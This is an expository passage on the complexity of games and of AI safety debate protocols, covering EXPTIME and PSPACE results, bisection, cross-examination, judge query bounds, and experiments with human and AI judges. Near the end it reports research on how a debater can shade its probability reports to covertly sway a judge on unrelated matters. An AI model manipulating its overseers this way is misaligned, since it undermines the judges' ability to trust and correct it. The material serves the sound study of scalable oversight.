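A sensible game of Go would not produce a position like this. Lichtenstein and Sipser say that their result has no direct bearing on perfect play from an empty board. Aviezri Fraenkel and Lichtenstein likewise thought that players would find it hard to reach their chess positions from any reasonable starting point. A hardness result rules out a fast method that works for *every* position, but the hard positions may be rare.

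### Why turn limits matter

Lichtenstein and Sipser could not show that Go was in PSPACE, so they could not say it was PSPACE-complete. Stones come off the board in Go, and kings in checkers can move back and forth, so a game may last for exponentially many moves, even though the board takes only polynomial memory. Such games therefore resemble alternating machines with polynomial memory and unlimited time, which solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

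According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. Since P ≠ EXPTIME is a theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can play these games perfectly. We can't conclude the same about Hex without a proof that P ≠ PSPACE.

A limit on the number of moves brings the games back into PSPACE. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes such a rule for checkers. On an n × n board, the game is a draw if each player makes n³ moves in a row without anyone capturing a piece or advancing one that isn't a king. There are fewer than n² pieces, and each can advance fewer than n times before it becomes a king. So there can be at most about n³ captures and advances, and the game ends within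 O(n⁶) moves. A debate has no draws, so Alice argues that the player to move can force a win, and a draw counts as a win for Bob.

Some rules end the game differently, by forbidding any position from occurring twice. This makes every game finite, and yet it makes finding the winner harder:

| Rule for long games | Checkers | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| polynomial limit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
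| no limit | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete (Japanese rules) |
| no position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | unknown (Chinese rules) |

When a game bans repeated positions, the legal moves depend on both the current board and the positions that have already occurred, and the list of past positions can be exponentially long. Even on a 4 × 4 board, this dependence on history slowed the Go-solving program MIGOS by a factor of more than 1,000, according to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026).

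Robson asked about the complexity of Go under Chinese rules more than 40 years ago. Bläser and Czerner made the first progress by proving that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a compact description of the game so far. This description is a circuit that takes a position and outputs whether it has already occurred. They compare the circuit to a judge who rules on whether a move is legal. It remains open whether the problem is equally hard when the input is only a position.

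Removing the limit on the number of moves also makes puzzles harder. According to *Constraint Logic*, the natural complexity class for one-player games is NP if the number of moves is polynomial and PSPACE if it is unlimited. For two-player games, the corresponding classes are PSPACE and EXPTIME.

### Ordinary boards

The theorems are about games on n × n boards because classes such as PSPACE describe how the work grows with the size of the input, and a fixed board limits that size. An 8 × 8 chess board or a 19 × 19 Go board allows a finite number of positions. In principle, a table could list the best move in each position, and looking up a move would take a fixed amount of time. For Go the table would need up to 3^361 entries, a number with 173 digits, but that is still a constant. Go is natural to generalize because people already play it on several sizes of board, while generalizing chess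 requires inventing larger armies that have one king and more of every other piece as the board grows.

Proofs that a problem is hard at one particular size are rare. Fortnow describes one by Stockmeyer and Meyer, who showed that any circuit that decides which sentences of up to 616 symbols are true in a certain logical theory of the whole numbers needs more than 10^123 gates. Stockmeyer calculated that such a circuit would fill the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for 19 × 19 Go.

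### Are board games a good model of argument?

Irving and colleagues use Go to explain debate. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go far better than any human, recommends a move. A novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

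Much of the analogy between games and debates holds up. Checking that each move was legal and adding up the points is easy, however deep the play was. The moves also work like challenges in an argument. In Lichtenstein and Sipser's Go position, each stone is a threat that the opponent must answer or lose. At the end of Geography, Bob in effect says "this clause is false" and Alice replies "no, this literal is true".

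The rules of Go determine who wins, so they can't produce a wrong answer, and changing them changes the question. If we add a move limit to chess, a position that White can win only by playing for exponentially long becomes a draw, and "draw" is then the correct answer. The number of primes below 2^100, however, doesn't depend on the limit we put on a debate about it. Someone has to design the debate so that the debater with the right number can win within the limit, and then prove that the design works. Bisection and each reduction from TQBF come with such a proof.

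For most factual disputes there is no such proof. Suppose a judge always rules for whoever quotes more statistics. This game has clear rules, a quick final check, and a winning strategy for one of the players, but that player need not be the one who is right. When the judge is a person, we can't choose the rules as freely as in the theorem, and we need experiments to find out whether the person tends to rule for the debater who is right. In some cases, no judge could do so. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that someone has flipped but never reveals. However skilfully two debaters argue about it, the result will have nothing to do with how the coin landed.

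## Why can the judge decide after seeing one path through the argument tree?

The judge in these debates checks one leaf of an exponentially large tree. Depending on the debate, the leaf is an assignment of values, a step of a machine or a number. As in the proofs for formulas and bisection, Alice can keep the value at 1 all the way down if the root has value 1, and Bob can keep it at 0 if the root has value 0. With correct play, the leaf therefore has the same value as the root, so the judge can find the root's value by computing the leaf's.

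The judge can't compute the values higher up, so it has to rely on the debaters for everything above the leaf.

### The tree, the strategy and the transcript

Take a debate of 100 moves, one bit each, in which Alice moves first.

| Object | Size | Who writes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Argument tree | 2^100 leaves, about 10^30 | nobody |
| One player's winning strategy | 2^50 leaves, about 10^15 | nobody |
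| Transcript | 100 bits, ending at one leaf | the debaters, for the judge |

A strategy branches only at the opponent's 50 turns, so its number of leaves is the square root of the number in the full tree. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-playing programs, gives the general rule that a tree with w options per move and d moves has w^d leaves, while a strategy has about w^(d/2). In chess, with about 35 options per move, there are about 1.8 billion positions six moves ahead, and a strategy for one side covers 42,875 of them.

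One could also write Alice's strategy as a table of instructions. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) defines a strategy similarly, with each of her variables given by a function of Bob's earlier bits. Her first move needs one entry. Her second depends on one of Bob's bits and needs two entries, and her fiftieth depends on 49 of his bits and needs 2^49. The whole table has 2^50 − 1 entries and would take up about 140 terabytes, but a single debate uses only 50 of those entries.

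Alice doesn't need the table if she can produce the right entry whenever Bob's moves call for it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) summarizes the 2018 proposal as one in which the debaters understand the full tree and the human verifies one path. The theorem requires a little less than understanding the full tree, because Alice only has to find a good move in the 50 positions she faces, though she can't know in advance which ones they will be.

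Any strategy for Alice keeps one option at each of her turns and both options at each of Bob's. Any strategy for Bob does the reverse, so the two strategies share exactly one path from the root to a leaf. That path is the transcript, and it is the only part of either strategy that the judge sees.

Branches that the debate never visits still affect the judge's decision, because a debater could have chosen them. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game that illustrates this. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it must decide which it is. The players argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green because it is part of the cat's eye. If she is lying about the colour, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right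 about the colour, and the judge has learned it without seeing the pixel. This only works if Bob knows the colour and is trying to win.

### What exactly does the theorem guarantee?

For every question, the guarantee is this:

> If the debater who is defending the correct answer follows a winning strategy, the verdict is correct, whatever the other debater does.

Only the debater who is right has to play optimally, and the opponent can play well, badly or at random. But the judge doesn't know which debater is right, so it has to trust that whichever one is will also play well enough.

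*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of the same form for a newer protocol, except that the honest debater may fail with a very small probability when the original claim is false. The paper contrasts this with a weaker guarantee, in which the honest debater can beat each dishonest strategy but may need a different strategy against each. The two guarantees are equivalent in the theorem's game. If every strategy of Alice's loses to some strategy of Bob's, Alice has no winning strategy, so Bob must have one that beats all of hers. This argument can fail when debaters are limited to strategies they can compute quickly.

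The condition in the guarantee concerns how a debater chooses moves, and a transcript doesn't show this. Take the three-variable formula from earlier and suppose that x is already fixed at 0. What remains is

∀y ∃z ¬y ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

This formula is false, because Bob can play y = 1 and make the first clause fail. But if he plays y = 0 by mistake, Alice replies z = 1, all three clauses are true, and the judge rules for her.

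Now suppose x is fixed at 1 instead. The first clause is satisfied, and the remaining formula is true. Bob may again play y = 0 and Alice reply z = 1, and the judge again rules for her. This time the verdict is right, although the same moves led to a wrong verdict in the earlier debate. With two variables left, the judge could work out the answer alone and notice Bob's mistake there, but it couldn't do so with 100.

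A transcript is evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on what we know about the debaters. The verdict can be wrong only if the debater with the right answer loses from a winning position. If we think this happens in at most one debate in a hundred, we should expect at most one wrong verdict in a hundred. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go. The winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

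A witness for an NP problem, such as the list of 300 mutual friends on Facebook, is different because we can check it regardless of who made it or how. Alice needs only one good leaf, and the witness is that leaf. Once Bob has moves too, a win for Alice shows only that the replies he chose didn't work. To prove that no replies would have worked, she would have to show the judge her whole strategy.

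### Could Alice hand over a compressed strategy?

A short rule such as "z = ¬y" can sometimes replace the full table. The one-line rule "Search the whole tree below the current position and choose an option with value 1" describes a winning strategy for every true formula, but the judge does not have time to carry it out.

A useful description must therefore be quick to run as well as short. We can require Alice to describe her strategy with *circuits*, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A circuit with few gates is quick to run. Does every true formula have a winning strategy made of circuits of polynomial size?

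If so, PSPACE equals Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as *A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and Luu, 2023) proves. The proof amounts to the earlier two-move debate, in which Alice writes down her rules, now as one circuit for each of her variables, and Bob names replies to defeat them. The judge can run the circuits on his replies and evaluate the formula in polynomial time. If the formula is false, Bob has a strategy that beats every strategy of Alice's, so he plays it against her circuits and writes down his replies.

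(Each circuit may use only those of Bob's variables that come earlier in the formula. Otherwise Alice would be answering objections that he hasn't made yet.)

An earlier paper, *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis* (2018), had shown that a similar assumption would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level, which is a weaker conclusion. Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved the stronger version while examining a paper by Valerii Sopin, who claimed that the hierarchy equals PSPACE. Sopin replaced Alice's moves with functions but didn't limit their size. He also tried to rearrange the quantifiers and then check, for each pair of one Alice variable and one Bob variable, that swapping the two did no harm. Whether a swap does harm can depend on the values of all the other variables. If Alice and Bob have n variables each, there are n² pairs and 2n − 2 other variables, so there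 are n² × 2^(2n−2) cases to check. With 50 variables each, the 2,500 pairs produce about 10^33 cases.

Nobody has proved that some strategies are impossible to compress. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time procedure could compute which option Alice should take at every turn, and one can turn any such procedure into circuits of polynomial size. A proof that some true formulas have no small circuits for Alice would therefore prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

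Even a single exchange is hard to analyse. Suppose Bob writes a string and Alice must reply with one that satisfies a given formula, whenever such a reply exists. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that small circuits can always find her reply if and only if all NP problems have polynomial-size circuits. Ruling out such circuits would prove that P ≠ NP. So the belief that Alice can't always compress her strategy is unproved, but about as well supported as the usual beliefs about complexity classes.

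### Why can't a debater change arguments?

Irving and colleagues explain this with a debate about where to go on holiday, in which the debaters choose their own answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

Suppose Alice, instead of mentioning the passport, had said "Wait, no… Hawaii!" In an ordinary conversation this would be a good suggestion, and Hawaii might even be the best choice, but under the rules of the debate she should lose. She claimed that Alaska was the best destination, Bob answered with a better one, and she had no reply. If she could switch destinations, she could save her favourite for the last move, when Bob could no longer criticize it.

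In the bisection protocol, Alice could win with a false claim if she were allowed to switch midpoints after Bob chose which half to dispute. For the earlier machine that goes through 1, 3, 9, 10, 13, 5 and 15, she falsely claims that 1 leads to 15 within four steps and names 9 as the midpoint. Bob disputes the second half, because 9 doesn't lead to 15 within two steps. If Alice can then switch to 13, the disputed half becomes "13 leads to 15 within two steps", which is true, and she wins. Each half of her claim is true for some midpoint, but no midpoint makes both halves true. Bob can catch her only because she has to name one midpoint before she knows which half he will dispute.

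A debater who changes an earlier choice starts down a second path through the tree. The leaf at the end of that path doesn't reflect Bob's answer to the original choice. The judge would have to track both paths, and more as the debaters kept changing their minds. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other during a discussion. They have in mind debaters at the end of training, who already use their best arguments and so have no reason to switch.

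The judge shouldn't stop the holiday debate as soon as the answer seems clear. A judge who has forgotten about the passport will think Bali is obviously right after Bob's first move, then switch to Alaska after Alice's objection if they haven't heard of the expedited service. Irving and colleagues have the debate continue until one side resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

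### Why is it enough to refute one point?

In bisection, as in the debate about counting primes, Alice's argument requires all its parts to be true, so one false part refutes it. Bob can therefore ignore the rest, and the debate can follow a single path.

Competitive debaters follow nearly the opposite rule, since they lose points for every argument they leave unanswered. Under that rule, a dishonest debater could make fifty bad arguments and win because the opponent had time to refute only forty. If one refutation decides the debate, each bad argument gives the opponent another chance to win. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may find this unintuitive. Suppose Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one is misleading. A judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one, and would need explicit instructions not to.

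Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence fit the rule less well, because they can still hold when one piece is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated that confidence. They think this needs testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

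Li and colleagues consider the claim that most published papers in a field support some assumption. Alice lists every paper and marks two thirds of them as supporting the assumption. A single mistake in her list wouldn't disprove the claim. But if at most half of the papers really support the assumption, then at least a quarter of those she marked as supporting it don't. Bob can pick one of these, and Alice then has to defend what she said about it. The debate can still narrow to one paper because Alice committed to an answer for every paper before Bob chose.

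### An early test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two players see an image that the judge can't see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of six or four, and the judge then decides which digit it is. The players may reveal only pixels that aren't black and can't lie about them, but they can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

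The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. They didn't train it further during the debates. Training it together with the debaters would have required telling it the right answers, which a debate is supposed to find.

The players chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, without any training. This method explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, the players tried 10,000 continuations and ran the judge's network at the end of each. This approximates optimal play, and it was feasible because the debates were so short.

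In the main version, the liar has to name a wrong digit at the start, and the judge chooses between the two digits named. In the other version, the liar doesn't have to name one and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

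With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to a digit, debate reduced the judge's error rate from about 41% to 11%. The liar did much better without committing, because it could open with the same pixels and then argue for an 8 or a 9 depending on how the honest player responded. With four pixels, debate improved on random pixels by less than 12 percentage points when the liar didn't commit, compared with 37 when it did.

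The judge has an easier task in the last column than with random pixels, because in a debate with commitment it chooses between two digits instead of ten. To compensate, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded. The version without commitment is more directly comparable to random pixels, since the judge considers all ten digits in both cases. The gains in that version are smaller but still clear.

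Moving second was an advantage, as it is in the formula game. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proves that moving second is never a disadvantage in a general model of such games.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest player could refute the 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow that move. If the rules forbid the move that would expose a lie, the honest player may have no winning strategy.

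The experiment illustrates how a few well-chosen pieces of evidence can help a judge more than random ones, and how much commitment matters. It doesn't test the theorem's main idea, that a short debate can substitute for a huge computation. The judge was limited by being unable to see the picture, not by being unable to think the matter through. Irving and colleagues deliberately replaced a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more".

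The players also couldn't make claims about pixels they hadn't revealed, so they had no equivalent of a midpoint to challenge. Kovařík and Carey show that if the answer depends on N features and each player can reveal N of them, the honest player can reveal everything relevant, but with fewer rounds the debate can end in the wrong answer. The number of rounds needed to guarantee the right answer in such a game therefore grows with the amount of relevant evidence, whereas bisection needs only about 100 rounds for 2^100 steps.

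The experiment also didn't involve language, human judges or debaters that had to learn to debate. Researchers have tested all of these since, with mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about unfamiliar technologies, with three short turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. There were only two options, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from about 85% to 90% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%.

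These debates were also short, and it isn't clear that current systems gain much from longer ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates about code and logic problems in which one AI system proposed an answer and another criticized it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. But removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique provided most of the benefit. In the theorem, by contrast, the power to settle all of PSPACE comes from the moves after the first one or two.

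## How little of the debate does the judge need to read?

In every protocol so far, the judge reads the question and the whole transcript. A polynomial-time judge can do this, but the transcript may be very long. If a machine's configurations are a million bits long, a debate that bisects its run produces a transcript of about a trillion bits. The question can also be too long to read. Irving and colleagues give the example "What is the best article about cats?", where the question includes the whole internet, and they suggest that the debaters show the judge small parts of it.

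*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, shows that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits, including the bits it reads of the question. For the trillion-bit transcript, 46 bits are enough.

### Reading 23 bits out of a million

The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the number of bits the judge must read, in the worst case, in the best debate that anyone could design for the problem. As before, the debater with the right answer must have a winning strategy. Bits of the question and bits of the transcript count equally. The judge can jump straight to any bit and choose the next one in light of what it has read. The transcript may be as long as the debaters like. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

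Suppose Alice claims that a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones, and Bob disputes it. A judge working alone has to read the whole string, because changing any one bit changes the answer. In the debate, Alice writes down a record. Her first entry should be 1 if the first two bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Her second entry should do the same for the first three bits, and so on, for 999,999 entries. Bob then gives the number of one entry. The judge reads this number, the entry, and the two bits that determine it (the previous entry and the next bit of the string or, for the first entry, the first two bits of the string). Bob wins if the entry is wrong given those two bits, or if it is the last entry and equals 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

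If the number of ones is odd, Alice writes a correct record and Bob has nothing to point to. If it is even, a correct record ends in 0, and Bob points to the end. If Alice ends the record with a 1 instead, at least one entry does not follow from the two bits before it, because otherwise the whole record would be correct. Bob points to one such entry.

His number takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The judge reads three more, so it reads 23 in total.

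This is cross-examination, the two-move protocol in which Alice writes out a computation and Bob points to a mistake. Alice's entries are the outputs of the gates in a circuit, and the protocol works for any circuit whose gates have two inputs each. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads at most ⌈log m⌉ + 3 bits.

### Cross-examining the judge

Alice can't write out an exponentially long computation, but she can write out what a polynomial-time judge would do in a debate about it. The new debate goes like this:

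1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate, for example by bisection. The new judge doesn't read it yet.
2. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that carries out the original judge's procedure H on the question and the transcript.
3. Bob names one gate.
4. The new judge reads Bob's number, the value of that gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the value is wrong for those inputs, or if he has named the output gate and its value is 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

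When a gate's input is a bit of the question or the original transcript, the judge reads that bit directly, so Alice can't misquote it.

If the right answer is yes, Alice wins the original debate, H really does output 1, and a correct list of gate values leaves Bob with no valid complaint. If the right answer is no, Bob wins the original debate, so H outputs 0. Alice must either admit this at the output gate or give some gate a wrong value. (In the paper's version, the debater who writes out the gates is also called Alice but argues for "no". Swapping the sides changes only which output value Bob may point to.)

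In the bisection debate with million-bit configurations, a circuit for the original judge needs about six gates per midpoint bit to update the ends of the disputed stretch. Over a million rounds, that is about 6 × 10^12 gates. Bob needs 43 bits to name one gate, and the new judge reads 46 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. That figure is log n without the constant factor, which depends on the problem. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, for example, Bob's number takes 60 bits, which is still tiny compared with the transcript.

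Cross-examining the new judge wouldn't reduce the number further. The new judge must be able to check any of the m gates, so its circuit is about as large as the old one, and Bob's number would be just as long.

### The main theorem and the meaning of "/poly"

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

PSPACE/poly = the problems with debate query complexity O(log n).

The suffix "/poly" means that the judge also receives an *advice string*, which is polynomially long and depends only on the length of the question. For example, all questions of length 1,000 come with the same advice. The judge can trust this advice, and the definition doesn't require a method for computing it.

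The theorem needs this suffix because query complexity treats each length separately. Each n can have a different judge, and no single algorithm has to produce them all. Suppose a string of n zeros stands for the question "Does the nth program on a certain list ever halt?" No algorithm can answer all such questions, but there is only one of each length, so the judge for that length can have the answer built in and read nothing. In Theorem 1, by contrast, one judge has to handle questions of every length.

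Cross-examination gives one direction of the theorem. A problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate whose judge is a circuit of polynomial size. If the circuit has n^c gates, cross-examination replaces it with a judge that reads c log n + 3 bits of the debate.

For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a log n bits, for some constant a. The first place it reads is fixed, the second can depend on the first bit and so is one of two places, the third is one of four, and so on. There are therefore fewer than 2^(a log n) = n^a places it could look at. The advice can be a table of polynomial size that lists where to look after each possible sequence of bits and which verdict to give at the end.

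The transcript may still be far too long, but the debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads. If a later move depends on what the opponent wrote in a skipped round, a debater with a winning strategy assumes that the opponent wrote a 0 there and works out the reply privately. This works because the strategy wins against every opponent, including one who writes that 0. The shortened debate has polynomial length, a polynomial-time judge and polynomial advice, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

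### Why the judge has to read about log n bits

In the debate about odd and even, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits. For any position i, if two strings differ only at i, one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number. We can then build a transcript in which Alice follows her winning strategy for the odd string and Bob follows his for the even string, each replying to what the other writes.

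Alice has played optimally in this transcript if the question is the odd string, and Bob has if it is the even string. The judge must therefore rule for Alice in the first case and for Bob in the second. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a judge that doesn't read bit i of the question gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

The same construction works for every i, so the judge must be able to look at each of the million positions. A judge that reads only 19 bits has at most 524,287 positions it could look at, which is too few. In general, the judge must read at least log n bits whenever each bit of the question can affect the answer.

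Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. Once the coins have landed, the judge behaves like an ordinary one. If it reads fewer bits than that, there are fewer than n/8 positions it could ever look at. For at least seven eighths of the positions, then, it can't tell the two strings in the pair apart and gets one of them wrong, so its error rate over all the pairs is at least 7/16. This holds however the coins land, so on at least one question its error rate is above a third. They also show how to replace any such judge with one that tosses no coins and reads about log(n + L) + 10 more bits, where L is the length of the transcript.

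It would be very hard to prove that a specific problem needs much more than log n bits. A problem solved by a circuit with m gates never needs more than log m + 3. So if somebody proved that a problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits, or 26 for a question of a million bits, they would also have proved that every circuit for it needs at least 8n gates. Most functions need far larger circuits than this, but nobody knows how to prove it for a specific problem in NP, and the best bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n. Either some problems in NP need at least a few bits more than log n, and proving it would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, or even the hard problems in NP have debates that need almost no reading.

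### A constant number of bits

The judge needs to read even less of the debate if it can toss coins and reading the question doesn't count toward the total. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that every problem in PSPACE has a debate from which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, whatever the question's length n. The judge chooses those bits after the debate, using about log n coin tosses. If the answer is yes and Alice plays optimally, the judge always rules for her. If the answer is no and Bob plays optimally, the judge wrongly rules for Alice with probability at most 1/2. Repeating the check 20 times on the same transcript reduces that probability to less than one in a million.

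The formula game shows why it is difficult to judge a debate by reading only a small part of it. Suppose the judge picks one clause at random and reads only the values of its three variables. If the formula is false, Bob may win the ordinary game by making just one clause in a million false, and this judge will almost certainly miss it.

Condon and colleagues found a way to translate every question in PSPACE into a formula without such near misses. Whenever the formula is false, Bob can keep at least some fixed fraction of the clauses false. If that fraction were 1%, a judge that checked 500 random clauses would find a false one more than 99% of the time, however many clauses the formula had. It follows that even a good estimate of how many clauses Alice can satisfy is PSPACE-hard to compute.

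In this debate, each move must include the player's replies to all the opponent's earlier challenges, because a judge that reads only a few moves of an ordinary debate can't tell whether they are consistent with the rest. If both players cooperate, their final moves contain a full set of values for the variables, and the judge evaluates the formula on them. If not, the judge picks an earlier round at random and looks for a contradiction with the final moves. For a false formula with n variables and a debate of g moves, Alice wins with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). With 100 variables and 2,000 moves, this is about 10%.

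At this stage, the judge still reads a few whole moves. To reduce this to a few bits, the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different moves differ in a large fraction of their bits. Alice then adds a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) that the judge would have ruled for her. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, guarantees that every "yes" answer to an NP problem has such a proof, which a judge can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

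This repetition makes the debate much longer. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, reduced the length to roughly the size of the original judge's circuit times a power of the logarithm of that size. He used codes designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. These codes make the debate *stable*, meaning that if the answer is no, Bob can ensure that Alice loses and that she would have to change a constant fraction of the transcript to win.

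(If the judge may toss coins, Bob doesn't even have to be clever, since Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which Bob simply writes random bits.)

The constant number of bits in Condon and colleagues' result counts only what the judge reads of the debate. Their judge also reads the whole question, so the result doesn't contradict the lower bound of log n − 3, which came from a judge that left one bit of the question unread.

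Mistakes are also easier to find in the coded debate than in cross-examination. In cross-examination, there may be only one wrong gate among trillions, so Bob has to tell the judge where it is, which takes log m bits. In the coded debate, there is so much evidence of cheating that the judge can look in random places. It needs about log n coin tosses, enough to pick one place in a transcript of polynomial length. Without coins, the judge would always look at the same few places for a given question. It could then try every way of filling them in and work out who wins without the debaters, so debates without coins settle only the problems in P.

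### How much does the judge have to remember?

A judge that can jump to a chosen place in the debate has a considerable advantage. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, study judges that have little memory and must read the debate from beginning to end. Without coin flips, a judge with about log n bits of memory can settle only problems in P. They proved that with coin flips and polynomial time, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

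In their debate, Alice and Bob choose the branches of an alternating machine, and Bob describes the machine's whole configuration after every step. The judge can't store a whole configuration to compare it with the next, so it secretly picks a random position at the start and watches only the three symbols starting there in each configuration.

If the right answer is yes, Bob can make the run end in rejection only by falsifying a symbol. If the configurations are 1,000 symbols long, the judge catches him with probability at least 1/1,000. The debaters therefore repeat the whole debate 5,000 times, with a new secret position each time, and the probability that Bob escapes detection every time is less than 1%. The position must be secret because Bob would otherwise put his error somewhere else.

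Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz later showed in *The Complexity of Debate Checking* that about log n coin tosses are enough. Coins don't help a judge whose only limit is polynomial time, since it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with or without them.

The table compares several judges, all of which may read the question freely. *Regular languages* are the problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones.

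| How the judge follows the debate | Memory | Coin tosses | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads a constant number of bits | polynomial | none | P |
| reads a constant number of bits | polynomial | about log n | PSPACE |
| listens to all of it in order | constant | none | regular languages |
| listens to all of it in order | constant | constant | P |
| listens to all of it in order | about log n | none | P |
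| listens to all of it in order | about log n | about log n | PSPACE |

### What the count leaves out

The judge reads less in cross-examination because the debaters write more. In the example with million-bit configurations, the original transcript would fill about 125 gigabytes, and Alice adds another 750 gigabytes of gate values. Bob has to go through all of this, and a single wrong gate that he misses can cost him a debate he had already won. The original judge would have run H itself, so Alice could not have cheated in this way. (What happens if the debaters can't do this much work is a separate question.)

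The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort. One bit might record whether an experiment was sound, and a judge can read it instantly, but an expert could need a week to check it. Li and colleagues instead count the questions put to a human, but this count can also mislead. They note that one question can be enough for a debate about a claim that splits into subclaims, but the protocol that achieves this takes as long as going through the entire tree of subclaims. With 99 subclaims per claim and five levels, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves.

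Cross-examination also requires a circuit for the judge's procedure that everyone can inspect. No such circuit exists for a human judge, so Alice can't write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a few queries are enough when the judge is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't exploit.

Training debaters would require so many debates that judging even short ones could take a lot of people's time. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. They expected the judge model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

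Finally, the count covers only what the judge needs for the verdict, and the judge may learn other things from the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several ways to win and can choose one that also influences the judge on some other matter. They analysed a form of cross-examination in which one debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shade its reports within that tolerance to reveal information about an unrelated hypothesis without hurting its chances of winning. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

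## How much must the debaters be able to compute?

Theorem 1 limits the judge to polynomial time but lets the debaters compute for as long as they like, which an honest debater needs. In the formula game, Alice faces a new TQBF question on each turn, with fewer variables each time. If she searches the tree by brute force at a billion evaluations a second, a move with 40 variables left takes up to 18 minutes, but a move with 100 left can take 40 trillion years.

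In the bisection protocol, Alice must compute about 2^99 steps of a 2^100-step run to find the state at the first midpoint. Bob needs to know that state too, or he can't tell which half to dispute.

For some problems, debaters can play optimally in polynomial time, but this can't be true for every problem in PSPACE unless P = PSPACE. If polynomial-time programs could play both sides of the formula game optimally, the judge could run them against each other and see who wins. That would solve TQBF, which is PSPACE-complete, in polynomial time without a debate.

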